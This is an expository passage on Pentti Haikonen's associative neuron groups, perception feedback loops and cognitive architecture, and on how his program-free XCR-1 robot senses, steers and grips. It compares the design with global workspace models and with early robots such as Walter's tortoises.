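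The synapses in the example learn from a single coincidence. The teacher shows a yellow ball and says "ball", which switches on the synapses from round and yellow to the "ball" neuron. The teacher then shows a red box and says "box", which switches on the synapses from square and red to the "box" neuron. When the teacher later shows an object without speaking, each neuron adds up the signals arriving through its synapses, and a *winner-takes-all* circuit lets only the highest sum through.

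The group produces the correct name for both objects it has been shown, but a red ball results in a tie, because round gives "ball" one point and red gives "box" one point. In a real circuit, a small difference between components might break the tie.

The teacher can solve this by showing the red ball and saying "ball". The "ball" neuron now has a link from red as well, and the red ball wins by 2 to 1:

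| Object shown | Before the extra lesson: ball–box | After the extra lesson: ball–box |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow ball | 2–0 | 2–0 |
| Red box | 0–2 | 1–2 |
| Red ball | 1–1 | 2–1 |
| Yellow box | 1–1 | 1–1 |

The lesson does not change the result for the yellow box, where the two words stay tied until the teacher names that object too. It also reduces the margin by which "box" wins when the group sees a red box, because red now counts towards both words. After a lesson on the yellow box, both colours would count equally towards both words, and shape would decide every case. The group would then name all four objects correctly, although it would still have wrongly learned to count red towards "ball".

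A wrong answer does not reinforce itself in this circuit, because a synapse compares its associative signal with the main signal and not with the neuron's output. If the red ball evokes "box" when nobody has said "box", the "box" neuron's main signal is off, so the neuron does not strengthen its link with the feature round.

### Learning from many balls

Correlative learning should remove the false links with colour and leave only the one with roundness, as in Doan's example of the many different balls. This is easy to see if the weights can take values between 0 and 1, and *Robot Brains* includes a version with continuous weights. Suppose each weight settles at the fraction of lessons on a word in which the feature was present, and that balls and boxes come equally often in five colours. The link from round to "ball" has a weight of 1, and the link from red has a weight of 0.2. A red ball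 gives "ball" a sum of 1.2 and "box" a sum of 0.2, so the colour no longer matters much.

The weights in the 2004 circuit can't weaken, because they switch on permanently, so learning has to stop the colour links from forming at all. Whether it does depends on what triggers a new entry in the register. In the circuit as Haikonen draws it, the trigger is the associative signal, so the synapse for red makes an entry only when something red appears. If the teacher shows nothing but balls, every red thing is a ball, every entry is a 1, and the link from red to "ball" forms after the fourth red ball.

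The link would stay off if the machine also saw many red things that weren't balls. But it would probably see oranges, plates and wheels too, and these would put 0s in the register for round. The control input could help by limiting learning to the lessons, though someone would still have to choose the lessons well.

Haikonen mentions that the main signal can trigger the entries instead, so that the synapses make an entry each time the machine hears "ball". This gives the result that Doan describes. The signal for round is on every time, so its link soon forms, while the register for red contains mostly 0s. A small risk of a false link remains. If a fifth of the balls are red and the order is random, four out of five successive balls will be red after about 260 balls on average, and the link will then be permanent. A longer register would make this rarer, but it would also slow learning and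 require more components.

### Interference

The tie over the red ball is a mild case of *interference*, in which one stored association disturbs the recall of another because they share signals. Interference has been the main obstacle to associative memories, and Haikonen says it is why they are not popular.

Choosing the right neuron is especially hard when one stored pattern is part of another. Suppose the machine has learned from many balls that only roundness matters, so the "ball" neuron has a single link, from round. The teacher then introduces the word "tomato", which gets links from round and red. A tomato gives "tomato" 2 points and "ball" 1, so the correct word wins. But a yellow ball gives each word 1 point, because both have a link from round and neither has one from yellow. Raising the threshold to 2 points makes the problem worse, because the "ball" neuron can then never switch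 on.

More lessons of the same kind won't help, since the "ball" neuron has already learned the correct associations. Correlative learning even makes such cases more common, because it reduces a word to the few features that all its examples share, and those features are likely to appear in other patterns too. The problem arises because the sum counts only the features that are present, so the absence of red subtracts nothing from the sum for "tomato".

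*Robot Brains* describes several designs for neuron groups besides the simple one with weights of 0 and 1. One is *bipolar*, meaning that it uses values of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so a missing feature can lower the sum. Another uses the *Hamming distance*, the number of places in which two patterns differ, and selects the neuron whose stored pattern differs least from the input. The book also describes enhanced versions of the simple and Hamming designs.

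When whole patterns are compared, the yellow ball matches "ball" better than "tomato". The stored pattern for "ball" has round on and the other three lines off, so it agrees with the yellow ball on round, square and red, and differs only on yellow. The pattern for "tomato" has red on as well, so it agrees only on round and square.

The drawback of comparing whole patterns is that an absent feature counts as evidence. Doan imagines a group that learns the word "ball" from both sight and touch. With simple weights, either sense alone can evoke the word, since extra links have no effect when their signals are off. If the group compares whole patterns, the idle touch lines count against "ball" whenever the machine sees a ball without holding it. The synapses would need a third setting for lines that should be ignored.

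### How much a neuron group can hold

In his reply to Doan, Haikonen claims that his remedies allow "interference-free use of the full capacity", and that an associative memory can hold as much as a random access memory (ordinary computer memory) of similar complexity. He adds that the memory also classifies its inputs if only part of its capacity is in use.

The Hamming design shows how this could be true. It has *n* input lines and one neuron for each stored pattern. When a stored pattern appears, its neuron matches it on all *n* lines. Every other neuron matches on at most *n* − 1, so the right neuron always wins, no matter how many patterns the group stores. Each synapse holds one bit of one pattern, which is as efficient as computer memory can be. With four lines there are sixteen possible patterns. If the group stores all sixteen, every input has an exact match and there is nothing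 left to classify. If it stores only a few, an unfamiliar input goes to the neuron with the nearest pattern, which amounts to classification.

So the claim is sound for ideal circuits, if this is what Haikonen means, but real circuits are less exact. Two patterns on 10,000 lines may differ on a single line, and the winner-takes-all circuit then has to distinguish a sum of 10,000 from one of 9,999. If the circuit adds up currents through resistors with typical errors of 1 per cent, the error in the total will be about as large as that difference. Haikonen's reply gives no measurements. The gains that Lesser and colleagues found in speech recognition and similar tasks suggest that his networks are useful, but they don't show how many patterns a large group can hold before it makes mistakes.

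Classical associative memories instead store many patterns in the same synapses. One well-known type, the bidirectional associative memory, links two layers of neurons so that a pattern on either layer can evoke its partner on the other. According to *Modelling of consciousness and interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2018), the number of stored pairs must be smaller than the number of neurons in the smaller layer. A memory with 15,000 neurons in one layer and 1,000 in the other can therefore store fewer than 1,000 pairs. A Hamming group with 1,000 neurons would hold 1,000 patterns, so the two limits are close.

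In 1969, David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins analysed a memory with 0-or-1 synapses that resembles Haikonen's simple design. They calculated that it could store up to 0.69 bits per synapse, close to the one bit per cell of a computer memory. It can reach this capacity only if the patterns are *sparse*, with very few lines on at a time. For a pattern on 1,000 lines, about ten should be on.

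Real sensory signals rarely suit an associative memory so well. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) explains that each input has to switch on only a few neurons, and that every neuron has to be active about equally often. If different inputs keep switching on the same few neurons, most of the memory goes unused. Even use is hard to achieve in Haikonen's architecture because his signals have to stand for features such as round and red, and an engineer can't even out their use without changing what they stand for.

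The rule for choosing winners also affects how much a memory can store. Hobson and Austin studied memories of the same general kind, whose output patterns are divided into sections with exactly one line on in each. A common rule switches on a fixed number of the strongest outputs wherever they are. Hobson and Austin's rule instead picks one winner in each section, and in simulations the memory could store more before it failed. This matters for Haikonen's groups because a single winner across the whole group works only when each word has one line, and a word represented by a pattern on many lines needs many winners.

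### The cost in hardware

The neuron group in Doan is an example of a useful size, with 1,000 neurons, one for each line of a sound pattern, and 15,000 associative inputs, 10,000 of them from the visual preprocessor. Each neuron needs a synapse for every input, so the group has 15 million synapses. The word "ball" switches on 270 of the neurons.

These patterns are far from sparse. If a typical image switches on 500 of the 15,000 input lines, linking it to a word like "ball" uses 500 × 270 = 135,000 synapses, or 0.9 per cent of the total. After 77 unrelated pairs, half the synapses would be on. The group might still tell clean, unrelated patterns apart, but it would probably have more trouble with a ball and an orange, which share many features.

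The number of components is a more immediate problem. With the four-cell shift register from the 2004 application, 15 million synapses would need 60 million memory cells and 75 million resistors, plus a comparator and a latch for each synapse. Doubling both the inputs and the neurons would quadruple these numbers, and a full machine would need many such groups. The older patent suggests storing the weights with fewer components, in the kind of analog memory found in speech-recording chips, and Haikonen's 2006 microchip used this kind of memory.

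A computer could hold the same 15 million weights in less than two megabytes. The older patent states that a program can simulate the neurons, with the weights in memory and the rest in software. In the hardware, all the synapses work at the same time, but a modern processor can add up 15 million products in a small fraction of a second. For a group of this size, Haikonen's main reason to build the circuits is therefore his belief that a simulation would lack qualia.

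## The perception feedback loop and the architecture built from it

A neuron group can link the word "ball" to the look of a ball, but it gives the machine no way to perceive what the word has evoked. A person who hears "ball" can picture one and then notice that the imagined ball was red. Haikonen calls this the problem of introspection. It is especially difficult for his theory because he treats consciousness as a form of perception, and the brain has no sensors for its own thoughts. His solution is to send the results of internal processing back into the circuits that handle the senses, so that the machine perceives a thought in the same way as a sight or a sound. Haikonen thinks that people, too, know what they are thinking only because they hear their inner speech.

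He calls the circuit that does this the *perception/response feedback loop*, and he builds every sense in the HCA from such loops.

### One signal round the loop

Haikonen explains the loop with a single feature signal in "You Only Live Twice", his paper in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005). Suppose the signal stands for red and a tomato is in front of the camera:

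1. The camera's preprocessor switches on the line for red.
2. The line enters a *feedback neuron*, which has a second input for a signal returning from inside the system. Its output is on if either input is on.
3. This output is the *percept*. Wires carry it to all the other modules, which Haikonen calls a *broadcast*.
4. The percept also enters a neuron group in its own module, as a main signal. The group's associative signals are the broadcasts from the other modules.
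5. The group's output returns to the feedback neuron, which closes the loop.

A full module has one such loop for every feature line, so it may have thousands of them side by side.

If someone takes the tomato away, the sensor signal stops, but the percept is already circulating in the loop. The neuron group passes its main signal on, so the percept returns and sustains itself for a while at a lower level. This gives the machine a short-term memory, and Doan calls this kind of storage the circulation method. If each trip round the loop returns 90 per cent of the signal, 35 per cent is left after ten trips, and with a threshold of 20 per cent the memory ends on the sixteenth trip. If the loop returned 100 per cent, the machine would keep seeing the tomato indefinitely.

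The loop can also produce a percept without input from the camera. When someone says "tomato" and there is none in view, the auditory module broadcasts the sound pattern. Earlier lessons have linked this pattern to red, so the neuron group in the visual module outputs the signal for red, which travels to the feedback neuron and becomes a percept. This is a *virtual percept*, and Haikonen counts it as imagination. It still stands for red because it is the same signal on the same wire. He chose this arrangement partly because it avoids a second set of circuits, and he cites brain-imaging evidence that people use the same brain areas to imagine a sight as to see it.

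When the sensor and the feedback both supply the signal, the percept can be stronger than either could produce alone. Haikonen calls this *priming*. A machine that heard barking behind a fence would prime its loops for the features of a dog. It might then detect a glimpse of brown fur between the boards that would be too faint to pass a threshold by itself. Haikonen thinks that expectation contributes to nearly everything people perceive. For example, they see the front of a house and imagine the back. He explains the psychologist James Gibson's *affordances*, the actions that objects seem to offer, in the same way. In Haikonen's view, a stone looks like a possible hammer because the sight of it evokes hammering through learned links.

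### Match, mismatch and novelty

The feedback neuron receives both what the sensor detects and what the rest of the system has evoked, so it is a convenient place to compare the two. A single line has four possible cases:

| Sensor signal | Feedback signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Match |
| On | Off | Novelty |
| Off | On | Mismatch |
| Off | Off | No signal |

Suppose the machine expects a yellow ball and a red one rolls into view. The line for round signals a match, the line for yellow signals a mismatch, and the line for red signals novelty. Haikonen counts the whole pattern as a match when the feedback is close to the sensory input, so the designer must decide how close is close enough. For example, a machine looking for any ball should accept the red one. To search for a ball, the machine can hold the ball's pattern in the loop, look around, and stop when the match signal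 comes on.

When the feedback is on but the sensor is off, the mismatch is ambiguous. The machine may be looking for a ball that isn't there, or it may be imagining one because somebody mentioned it. The line carries the same signals in both cases, so another circuit has to track which case applies.

In the AISB paper, Haikonen also asks how a machine could tell make-believe from things that are real but absent. Comparing the imagined event with memory would help, since familiar events are more likely to be possible. But a memory of something imagined may look just like a memory of something that happened. He suggests attaching some kind of true-or-false value to memories, but this leaves open how the machine would set the value correctly.

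### The colour of a tomato

Haikonen uses the question "What is the color of a tomato?" to show how the loops could direct attention. The word "tomato" evokes the virtual percepts small, round and red in separate sets of loops for size, shape and colour, which keep them circulating for as long as the machine needs them. The machine then has a vague image of a tomato but no answer, because the three signals are equally strong. The word "color" has its own learned links, which prime all the colour loops. These loops then broadcast red at a higher level than small and round, so red stands out as the answer.

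An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose each evoked signal has a strength of 1 and priming adds 0.5. Red rises to 1.5, while small and round stay at 1. Blue and green are also primed, but they start at 0 and reach only 0.5. A threshold of 1.2 lets only red through. If priming added 2 instead, every colour would pass the threshold, and the machine would answer with all the colours it has. Priming must therefore be too weak to produce a percept by itself.

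If the question had been about size, the same three signals would have been active, but different loops would have been primed. The machine doesn't need to store the sentence "tomatoes are red".

The example involves only one object, however. If the machine imagined a tomato on a lettuce leaf, the colour loops would carry both red and green, and neither signal would indicate which object it belonged to. This is a version of the *binding problem*. Haikonen's list of functions needed for imagination begins with the ability to evoke objects at different positions. An engineer could provide this by giving each position its own loops, but that would multiply the number of feature lines by the number of positions. The machine could also imagine the tomato and the leaf one at a time, but it would then need another way to represent that the tomato is on the leaf.

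### Token signals

Even for a single object, circulating the whole feature array every time the machine thinks of it would be wasteful. Haikonen points out that people can reach for a familiar object with their eyes closed and open their fingers by the right amount, without any clear mental image of it. He proposes that a small array of *token signals*, which may be a few of the object's own sensory signals, could stand in for the large one. The machine learns to link the token both to the full set of features and to the finger positions for grasping the object. A broadcast then only has to evoke the token, which evokes the finger positions directly.

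Tokens can save a lot of hardware. Suppose the feature array has 10,000 lines, the array for finger positions has 1,000, and the token has 100. Linking the features directly to the fingers takes 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million synapses. Linking the token to both arrays takes 100 × 10,000 + 100 × 1,000 = 1.1 million.

A token's drawback is that it omits most of the detail, so two objects with the same token would evoke the same grip. Haikonen connects tokens with the fact that people recognize things more easily than they describe them.

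### Modules without a common code

The HCA has a module for each sense. Each module contains one or more feedback loops and broadcasts its percepts to the other modules. Some modules handle signals from the machine's own body, and others drive its motors. The connections between modules run both ways, so a word can evoke an image and vice versa.

The modules learn to associate each other's signals with their own, without translating them into a shared language. The auditory module can't detect colour, but it receives the wire for red, which tends to be on when someone says "red" or "tomato". After enough coincidences, the wire evokes the sound pattern of the word. *Haikonen's Doctoral Thesis* uses the term "cross-module reportability" for a module's ability to report another's activity in its own terms. An engineer could add a sense of smell without designing a shared code for smells, because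 the other modules would learn which smell signals go with which of their own.

A drawback of the architecture is the amount of wiring it can require. If every module receives input from every other, *n* modules need *n*(*n* − 1) sets of connections, or 20 for five modules and 90 for ten. Each set may contain millions of synapses, unless tokens keep the arrays small.

The HCA also has no *central executive*, a part that would receive all the information and decide what to do next. Haikonen's 2005 paper explains how a train of thought could still have a direction. The previous thought, the current percepts and inner causes such as bodily needs together evoke several candidates for the next thought. The strongest candidate becomes the present thought, and only that one is broadcast to the rest of the system. Haikonen regards the present thought as conscious and the candidates as subconscious.

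The winning thought then affects the next round. If a plan runs into a mismatch or evokes something the machine has learned to avoid, that result helps determine which new candidates appear. If a line of thought leads nowhere, the machine must be able to return to where it started. Haikonen notes that this requires a short-term memory for the starting point and a way to suppress the candidates already tried, or the machine would repeat the same failed line of thought.

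In the full design, each loop also has a memory for sequences, which lets the machine learn what usually follows what. Without this memory, the machine has no sense of past events or time. Haikonen had not yet added it to the XCR-1 when he described the robot in 2011.

### What the 1999 simulations tested

The simulations in Haikonen's thesis were his first test of a system of cross-connected loops. According to the abstract of *Haikonen's Doctoral Thesis*, they verified that both the neuron and the cognitive system work. The abstract lists several features of the system that people commonly attribute to consciousness:

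- It has inner imagery and inner speech, and perceives them by returning them to the perception process.
- It distinguishes between representations evoked from outside and from inside.
- It has attention and short-term memory.
- Its modules can report one another's activity.

These are claims about mechanisms, and a simulation is a reasonable way to test them. If typing a word into the program evokes the right visual features, and they re-enter the visual loop, the wiring does what Haikonen designed it to do. Success with a small set of words and images would not show that the system works with a large one, where interference between similar patterns gets worse.

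### Conscious operation as joint attention

A feedback loop works the same way whether or not anyone would call the result conscious. In either case, the signal for red goes round, the neuron group adds its associations, and the percept goes out to the other modules. The loop alone therefore doesn't explain why people are aware of some percepts and not others. Haikonen proposes that the HCA operates consciously when all or most of its modules attend to the same object or event. A module attends to something when the percepts that win in its loops are about that thing.

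His reason is that the neurons link only signals that are active at the same time. If a dog barks and the visual, auditory and touch modules all carry signals about the dog, the machine can link its look, sound and feel into one memory. The modules can evoke this memory later, which allows the machine to report the event. The report can be to the system itself rather than to another person, and is available at once and for a while afterwards. If each module were occupied with something different, any new links would join unrelated things, and there would be no single event to remember.

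This fits well with Haikonen's view of pain, since a reaction that interrupts all other activity would turn every module to the injury. It also fits many cases of inattention. For example, a driver deep in conversation on a familiar road may later remember nothing of the last three traffic lights, even though he stopped at the red one.

But the driver is also a problem for the proposal. His eyes, hands and feet are occupied with the road, and only his hearing and speech with the conversation. If conscious operation depends on what most of the modules attend to, he should be conscious of the road and not the conversation. Haikonen could reply that some modules matter more than others, or that the driver's inner imagery follows the conversation and so part of his vision does too. Either reply would need a more exact rule than "all or most".

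The simplest way to reconcile the proposal with Haikonen's claim that consciousness depends on qualia is to let direct signals account for the qualia and joint attention for the reporting. This fits Haikonen's definition of consciousness, but the driver's signals for the red light were as direct as they would have been if he had noticed it. If directness is enough for qualia, the driver had an experience of red that he couldn't report even to himself. Otherwise, joint attention also helps to produce the qualia.

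The second option would weaken Haikonen's case against programs. Joint attention is a way of organizing modules, and a program can have modules that all process, remember and report the same event. His case against conscious software would then rest entirely on directness. He seems to accept this division, since he says only that joint attention would produce certain popular hallmarks of consciousness, such as reportability, and leaves inner experience for further research. On this reading, the proposal adds to the claim about qualia by explaining which percepts a machine could report, and the explanation would work equally well if Haikonen were wrong about programs.

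### Simulated perception and global workspaces

Haikonen cites a similar idea about the inner world from the Swedish physiologist Germund Hesslow, who holds that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* gives the three assumptions behind this view: the brain can activate its motor structures without carrying out the movement, it can activate its sensory areas from within, and real or simulated actions can evoke perceptions of their likely consequences.

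Haikonen's virtual percepts correspond to the second assumption. The third assumption describes a different return path from Haikonen's. In Hesslow's scheme, preparing to turn left evokes the view to the left, which may prompt another action, and so on. In the HCA, the loop runs within a single sense and any module can start it, so the word "tomato" evokes an image without imagined movement. The HCA can also follow Hesslow's path if a motor module sends the signal that evokes the image.

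Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, argues that Hesslow's hypothesis can explain the content of conscious thought but not what distinguishes conscious from non-conscious activity. Haikonen's loop has the same gap without the proposal about joint attention. Shanahan fills the gap with *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. According to Baars, many specialized brain processes run unconsciously in parallel. They compete and cooperate for access to a shared workspace. The winning coalition broadcasts its information to all the other processes, and the information broadcast this way is conscious.

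Shanahan combined the two ideas in a network of almost 40,000 simulated neurons that controlled a simulated robot. In one run, the robot faced a green cylinder, with a red one out of view to the right and a blue one out of view to the left. A training script had taught the network to prefer turning right at the sight of green, to expect red on the right and blue on the left, and to treat red as punishment and blue as reward. A purely reactive robot would have turned right. Shanahan's network held back the turn while the image of the green cylinder went through the workspace and evoked the image of the red one. This weakened the preference for turning right, so the network reloaded the green image and tried the left turn internally, which evoked the image of the blue cylinder. The robot then turned left, about 17 seconds after the green cylinder came into view.

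This is close to Haikonen's 2005 requirement that a thinking machine be able to abandon a line of thought and return to its starting point. The run shows that a network can do this with a few associations from a script. Shanahan admits that his system ignores many possible plans and can backtrack only crudely.

Shanahan's wiring differs from Haikonen's in two main ways. In Shanahan's model, brain areas compete to put one pattern into a shared workspace, which then sends it to all of them. In the HCA, each module broadcasts directly to the others and selects what to take up at its own inputs. Shanahan's workspace and the areas connected to it also share a format, arrays laid out like the camera image, so an area can hold a copy of whatever the workspace sends. The HCA's modules have no common format and can only learn to associate one another's signals. However, a shared workspace needs fewer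 connections. Ten areas need 20, one in and one out for each, while ten HCA modules would need 90.

Some workspace systems differ from the HCA much more than Shanahan's does. Ingenia's *Reverse Engineering the Mind* describes IDA, Stan Franklin's program for suggesting job postings, whose conscious area contains codes. Florida might be just the symbol "FL", so the program can suggest a posting there without being able to describe what it would be like. The article contrasts this with Haikonen's use of feedback networks to store and retrieve states.

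Shanahan's architecture, like Haikonen's, has no central executive. Shanahan compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network and says that it doesn't store or process anything itself. Haikonen's 2005 account of thinking was even closer to Baars, with one candidate winning and being broadcast while the others remain subconscious. Haikonen compares his architecture with those of Baars and Shanahan in a chapter of *Consciousness and Robot Sentience*.

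The two kinds of wiring lead to different accounts of the distracted driver. In a workspace design, only one pattern wins at a time, so the driver can be conscious of the conversation even if most of his brain is busy with the road. In the HCA, driving and talking can each occupy several modules without either one winning, and the machine may or may not reach joint attention. Broadcasting doesn't guarantee agreement in Shanahan's network either, because an area went quiet when it had no stored pattern close enough to the one in the workspace.

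## Senses, circuits and movement of the XCR-1 robot

The XCR-1 runs on a simplified version of the HCA, with one perception feedback loop each for hearing and vision, and simpler circuits for touch, knocks and petting. It is a small robot with three wheels, two wheel motors and a pair of gripper hands. Haikonen designed and built the mechanics and electronics himself, without commercial robot components. The lenses come from single-use cameras, and one sensor is an earphone from a toy. He wanted the simplest possible mechanics but included the gripper because he thought a robot that could only drive around would be too trivial.

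### Fewer than a thousand transistors

Most experimental robots have a microprocessor, and some also have a link to a larger computer. Haikonen compares the body of such a robot to an inkjet printer, because both are mechanical output devices controlled by a program. In the XCR-1, signals pass from the sensors through hardwired circuits and associative neurons to the motors, without a program at any stage.

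Haikonen chose this design mainly because he believes that qualia need direct signals. He also wanted to test the architecture under real conditions, because a simulation can easily leave out difficulties such as the noise of a robot's own motors. His third reason is economy, and he asks why anyone should use ten million transistors and thousands of lines of code when fewer than a thousand transistors and no code will do.

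The third reason is weaker than it sounds. The count presumably leaves out the chip that stores the robot's spoken words, because one second of recorded speech takes several thousand memory cells. Processors can also be much smaller than Haikonen's figure suggests. The 6502, which ran the Apple II home computer, had about 3,500 transistors, though it needed separate memory chips. To store another association, the XCR-1 needs another physical synapse, while a computer needs only a little more memory.

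Every synapse is built from separate components, so the robot's size and power supply allow only a small network. If a synapse took ten transistors, a thousand transistors would make at most a hundred synapses. Doan's example of a useful neuron group has 15 million synapses. If each took up one square centimetre of circuit board, the group would cover 1,500 square metres.

Neuron-group chips like the two that Haikonen had documented by 2006 would solve this problem, but he wrote in 2010 and 2011 that none were available. He therefore built each sense in the simplest form that would still demonstrate the principles.

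### Hearing, touch and quiet motors

The robot hears through a small microphone connected to *formant filters*. Formants are the frequencies that a speaker's mouth and throat amplify, and they differ from vowel to vowel. In a typical man's voice, the two lowest formants are near 300 and 2,300 hertz for the "ee" in "see", and near 700 and 1,100 hertz for the "ah" in "father". A filter that passes only frequencies around 2,300 hertz will respond to "ee" and not to "ah". A few such filters can tell some words apart, but they would confuse words that differ only in their consonants, such as "ball" and "tall". Haikonen admits that the method is very limited, but says that more filters, and detectors for short bursts of sound, would be straightforward to add.

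A noisy robot would have trouble hearing while it moved, so Haikonen used quiet motors of the kind made for audio equipment and avoided gearboxes. Small electric motors usually need gears because they spin too fast to drive a wheel directly. The XCR-1's motors drive the rims of the wheels, which reduces the speed without gears. For example, a spindle 2 millimetres across pressing on the rim of a 60-millimetre wheel turns thirty times for each turn of the wheel. The gripper motor turns a worm shaft, a kind of long screw, through a joint made of rubber tubing.

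The quiet motors also make it possible to detect knocks, because rattling gears would have produced vibrations of their own. Haikonen bolted a miniature magnetic earphone to the robot's body. An earphone normally turns an electrical signal into vibration, but it also works in reverse, so this one picks up the vibration from a blow to any part of the frame. A collision with a wall would presumably register as a blow too, because the circuit cannot distinguish shocks by their cause.

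Conductive foam covers the gripper hands and gives the robot a sense of touch. Some manufacturers pack semiconductors in this black foam, whose electrical resistance depends on how hard something presses on it. The robot also has a petting sensor on top, which Haikonen uses with the shock sensor to reward and punish the robot. Another sensor monitors the robot itself and produces a signal when there has been no other activity for a while.

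### Recognizing a target by its pulse

The XCR-1 has two photodiodes, components that turn light into an electrical signal, each behind its own lens. With them, the robot can detect only special targets that transmit pulses of infrared light, so it doesn't get a picture of its surroundings. Each kind of target pulses at its own frequency. Narrow filters behind the photodiodes separate the frequencies, so each kind of target turns on a different signal.

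This is much simpler than what Doan's imagined machine does, which is to recognize a yellow ball from its colour and shape. If someone swapped the transmitters of two objects, the XCR-1 would mistake each for the other, however different they looked. The signals still fit Haikonen's definition of sub-symbolic, because each stands for the pulse frequency that causes it. But a pulse frequency indicates an object only because Haikonen put the right transmitter in that object. Experiments with the robot can therefore show what the architecture does with a visual feature once it has one, but not how a machine would extract useful features from an ordinary scene.

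### From two targets to a firm grip

When two targets stand in front of the robot, A on the left and B on the right, light from both reaches the photodiodes, and the filters produce a signal for each. If both signals reached the steering circuit, A's would steer the robot left and B's would steer it right, so the robot might drive between the targets.

A selector circuit prevents this by suppressing one of the signals. The output of the neuron group in the visual feedback loop controls the selector, so the robot steers towards the target that the loop is attending to. What the robot has learned about the targets can affect the choice, as can a spoken command. For example, if the robot has learned to associate B with petting, it chooses B. Haikonen says that the choice between targets of equal value seems random. Small differences in the components or in the strength of the light may decide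 it.

The *direction detector* then compares how much of B's light reaches each photodiode. The target's image falls wholly or partly on each one, depending on the target's direction. Suppose the left photodiode gives a signal of 40 and the right one 60. At twice the distance, only a quarter of the light arrives, and the signals fall to 10 and 15. The difference shrinks from 20 to 5, but the right signal is still one and a half times as strong as the left. Haikonen's circuit uses this relative strength, so it can give a full signal for left, right or straight ahead at any distance.

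This signal goes to the neurons that drive the wheel motors, and the robot turns right. As it turns, the image of B moves across the photodiodes until the two signals balance and the robot drives straight ahead. If a wheel slips, the signals become unequal again and the robot corrects its course. Because of this feedback, the robot does not need precise parts or exactly matched motors, and it does not have to calculate the angle to the target.

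The robot ends up with B between its gripper hands. A sensor there detects the object, and the gripper motor starts to close the hands. The foam presses against the object, and the motor stops when the pressure reaches a set limit, so the robot holds the object firmly but not too hard. The same circuit works for wide and narrow objects because the motor stops at a set pressure rather than a set position.

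### Hard-wired, learned and missing functions

Much of this task depends on circuits that Haikonen wired for the purpose. Learning mainly affects which target the robot approaches and what else the sight of the target evokes. In the 2011 version, the functions divide roughly as follows:

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Detecting words and targets with filters | Hard-wired |
| Approaching a target that has no learned value | Hard-wired |
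| Steering towards the selected target | Hard-wired |
| Gripping an object at a set pressure | Hard-wired |
| Favouring or avoiding a particular target | Learned |
| Evoking signals in one sense from another | Learned |
| Remembering the order of events | Absent |
| Seeing ordinary objects | Absent |

Haikonen describes the hard-wired part as a set of motor routines and reactions that combine in different ways depending on the situation. Cognitive control can override them. For example, the robot normally approaches any target it sees, but it avoids one it has learned to associate with being hit.

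The most important function the robot lacked in 2011 was memory for sequences. The robot could learn that two signals occurred together, but it could not memorize a route with a left turn followed by a right turn.

Haikonen kept developing the robot. The 2012 edition of *Consciousness and Robot Sentience* covers searching for a target as well as selecting one, and *Yes and No* (Haikonen, 2014) returns to the match/mismatch function that such a search relies on. By the 2019 edition of *Consciousness and Robot Sentience*, the robot could recognize some words and interact verbally, still without a processor or program. In one of Haikonen's demonstration videos, it performs what he calls a "Christmas Present Task".

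The XCR-1's motor commands are mostly built in. *Imitation Without Mirror Neurons* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which Haikonen used separate circuit boards to show how a machine could learn its own. One board has a tone generator, and the other serves as an artificial ear that recognizes frequencies within one octave. A random signal makes the first board produce a tone. The second board detects it, and the associative neurons link the resulting percept to the signal that produced the tone. When the ear later picks up the same tone from outside, the link makes the generator repeat it. Haikonen thinks that people could learn to imitate in a similar way, by first making random movements and perceiving the results. Copying a spoken word would be harder, because it requires many sounds in the right order.

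### Earlier robots without programs

Robots had steered towards lights without a program long before the XCR-1. In 1949 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter demonstrated Elmer and Elsie, two electromechanical "tortoises" he had built at his home in Bristol. Each used just two valves (the glass amplifier tubes that came before transistors) and two relays (electrically operated switches). In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Holland reconstructs how the tortoises worked from Walter's notes, circuit diagrams and photographs.

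A tortoise had one light sensor, which pointed in the same direction as its driving wheel. In the dark, a motor kept turning the sensor and the wheel together, so the tortoise moved forward in loops while it scanned the room. When the sensor picked up a moderate light, a relay stopped the turning and the tortoise drove ahead at full speed. It usually drifted off course and lost the light, and the turning started again until the sensor found the light again. Each correction pointed the tortoise more directly at the light. If the light became too bright, the turning motor came on again and the tortoise veered away.

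When the tortoise bumped into something, its shell moved and closed a switch that fed the output of the second valve back into the first. This turned the amplifier into an oscillator, which flipped the relays about once a second, so the tortoise butted and turned until it was free. It could not respond to light during this time.

The tortoises could also choose between two equal lights, because the rotating sensor met one before the other. Walter described this as free will in the sense of unpredictability. But a tortoise could tell lamps apart only by brightness, and its experience at a lamp did not change what it did there the next time. Walter built a separate learning circuit, CORA (conditioned reflex analogue), to add to a tortoise. So a robot that learned by association without a program was not new in 2010 either.

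The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg later described even simpler wiring in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. One imaginary vehicle has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor speeds up the motor on the opposite side. A light on the left therefore makes the right wheel turn faster, and the vehicle swings towards the light and hits it at speed. If each sensor instead drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away. Although only a few wires connect the sensors to the motors, Braitenberg jokingly calls the first vehicle aggressive and the second a coward.

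Once the XCR-1 has selected a target, its steering is much like that of the first vehicle. Braitenberg also imagined a wire similar to Haikonen's synapse. This wire, called Mnemotrix, appears in a later vehicle and begins to conduct well when the two parts it connects are active at the same time.

Braitenberg's vehicles led him to the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, this means that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that produces the behaviour. The law also applies to the XCR-1, since someone who only watched the robot avoid a target could not tell whether it had learned to do so or Haikonen had wired it to.

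The XCR-1 differs most from these machines in its feedback loops. In a simple conditioned reflex, a learned signal sets off an existing reaction, so a whistle might make a machine move as if it had seen a light. In the XCR-1, the name of a target can evoke a virtual percept of it while the target is out of sight. This percept can influence which target the robot selects, set off a spoken word or acquire a new association. Haikonen gets all these effects from the same kind of neuron group, though an engineer could build a special circuit for any one of them.

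## The XCR-1 robot's self-talk and inner speech

When someone hits the XCR-1, it may say "me hurt". Haikonen compares this to young children talking aloud when they play alone, which lets adults follow what is going on in their minds. He wanted a similar way to follow what happens inside the robot. He calls the audible words the robot's *self-talk*, and the signal patterns in the auditory module that trigger them its *inner speech*.

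### From a blow to two words

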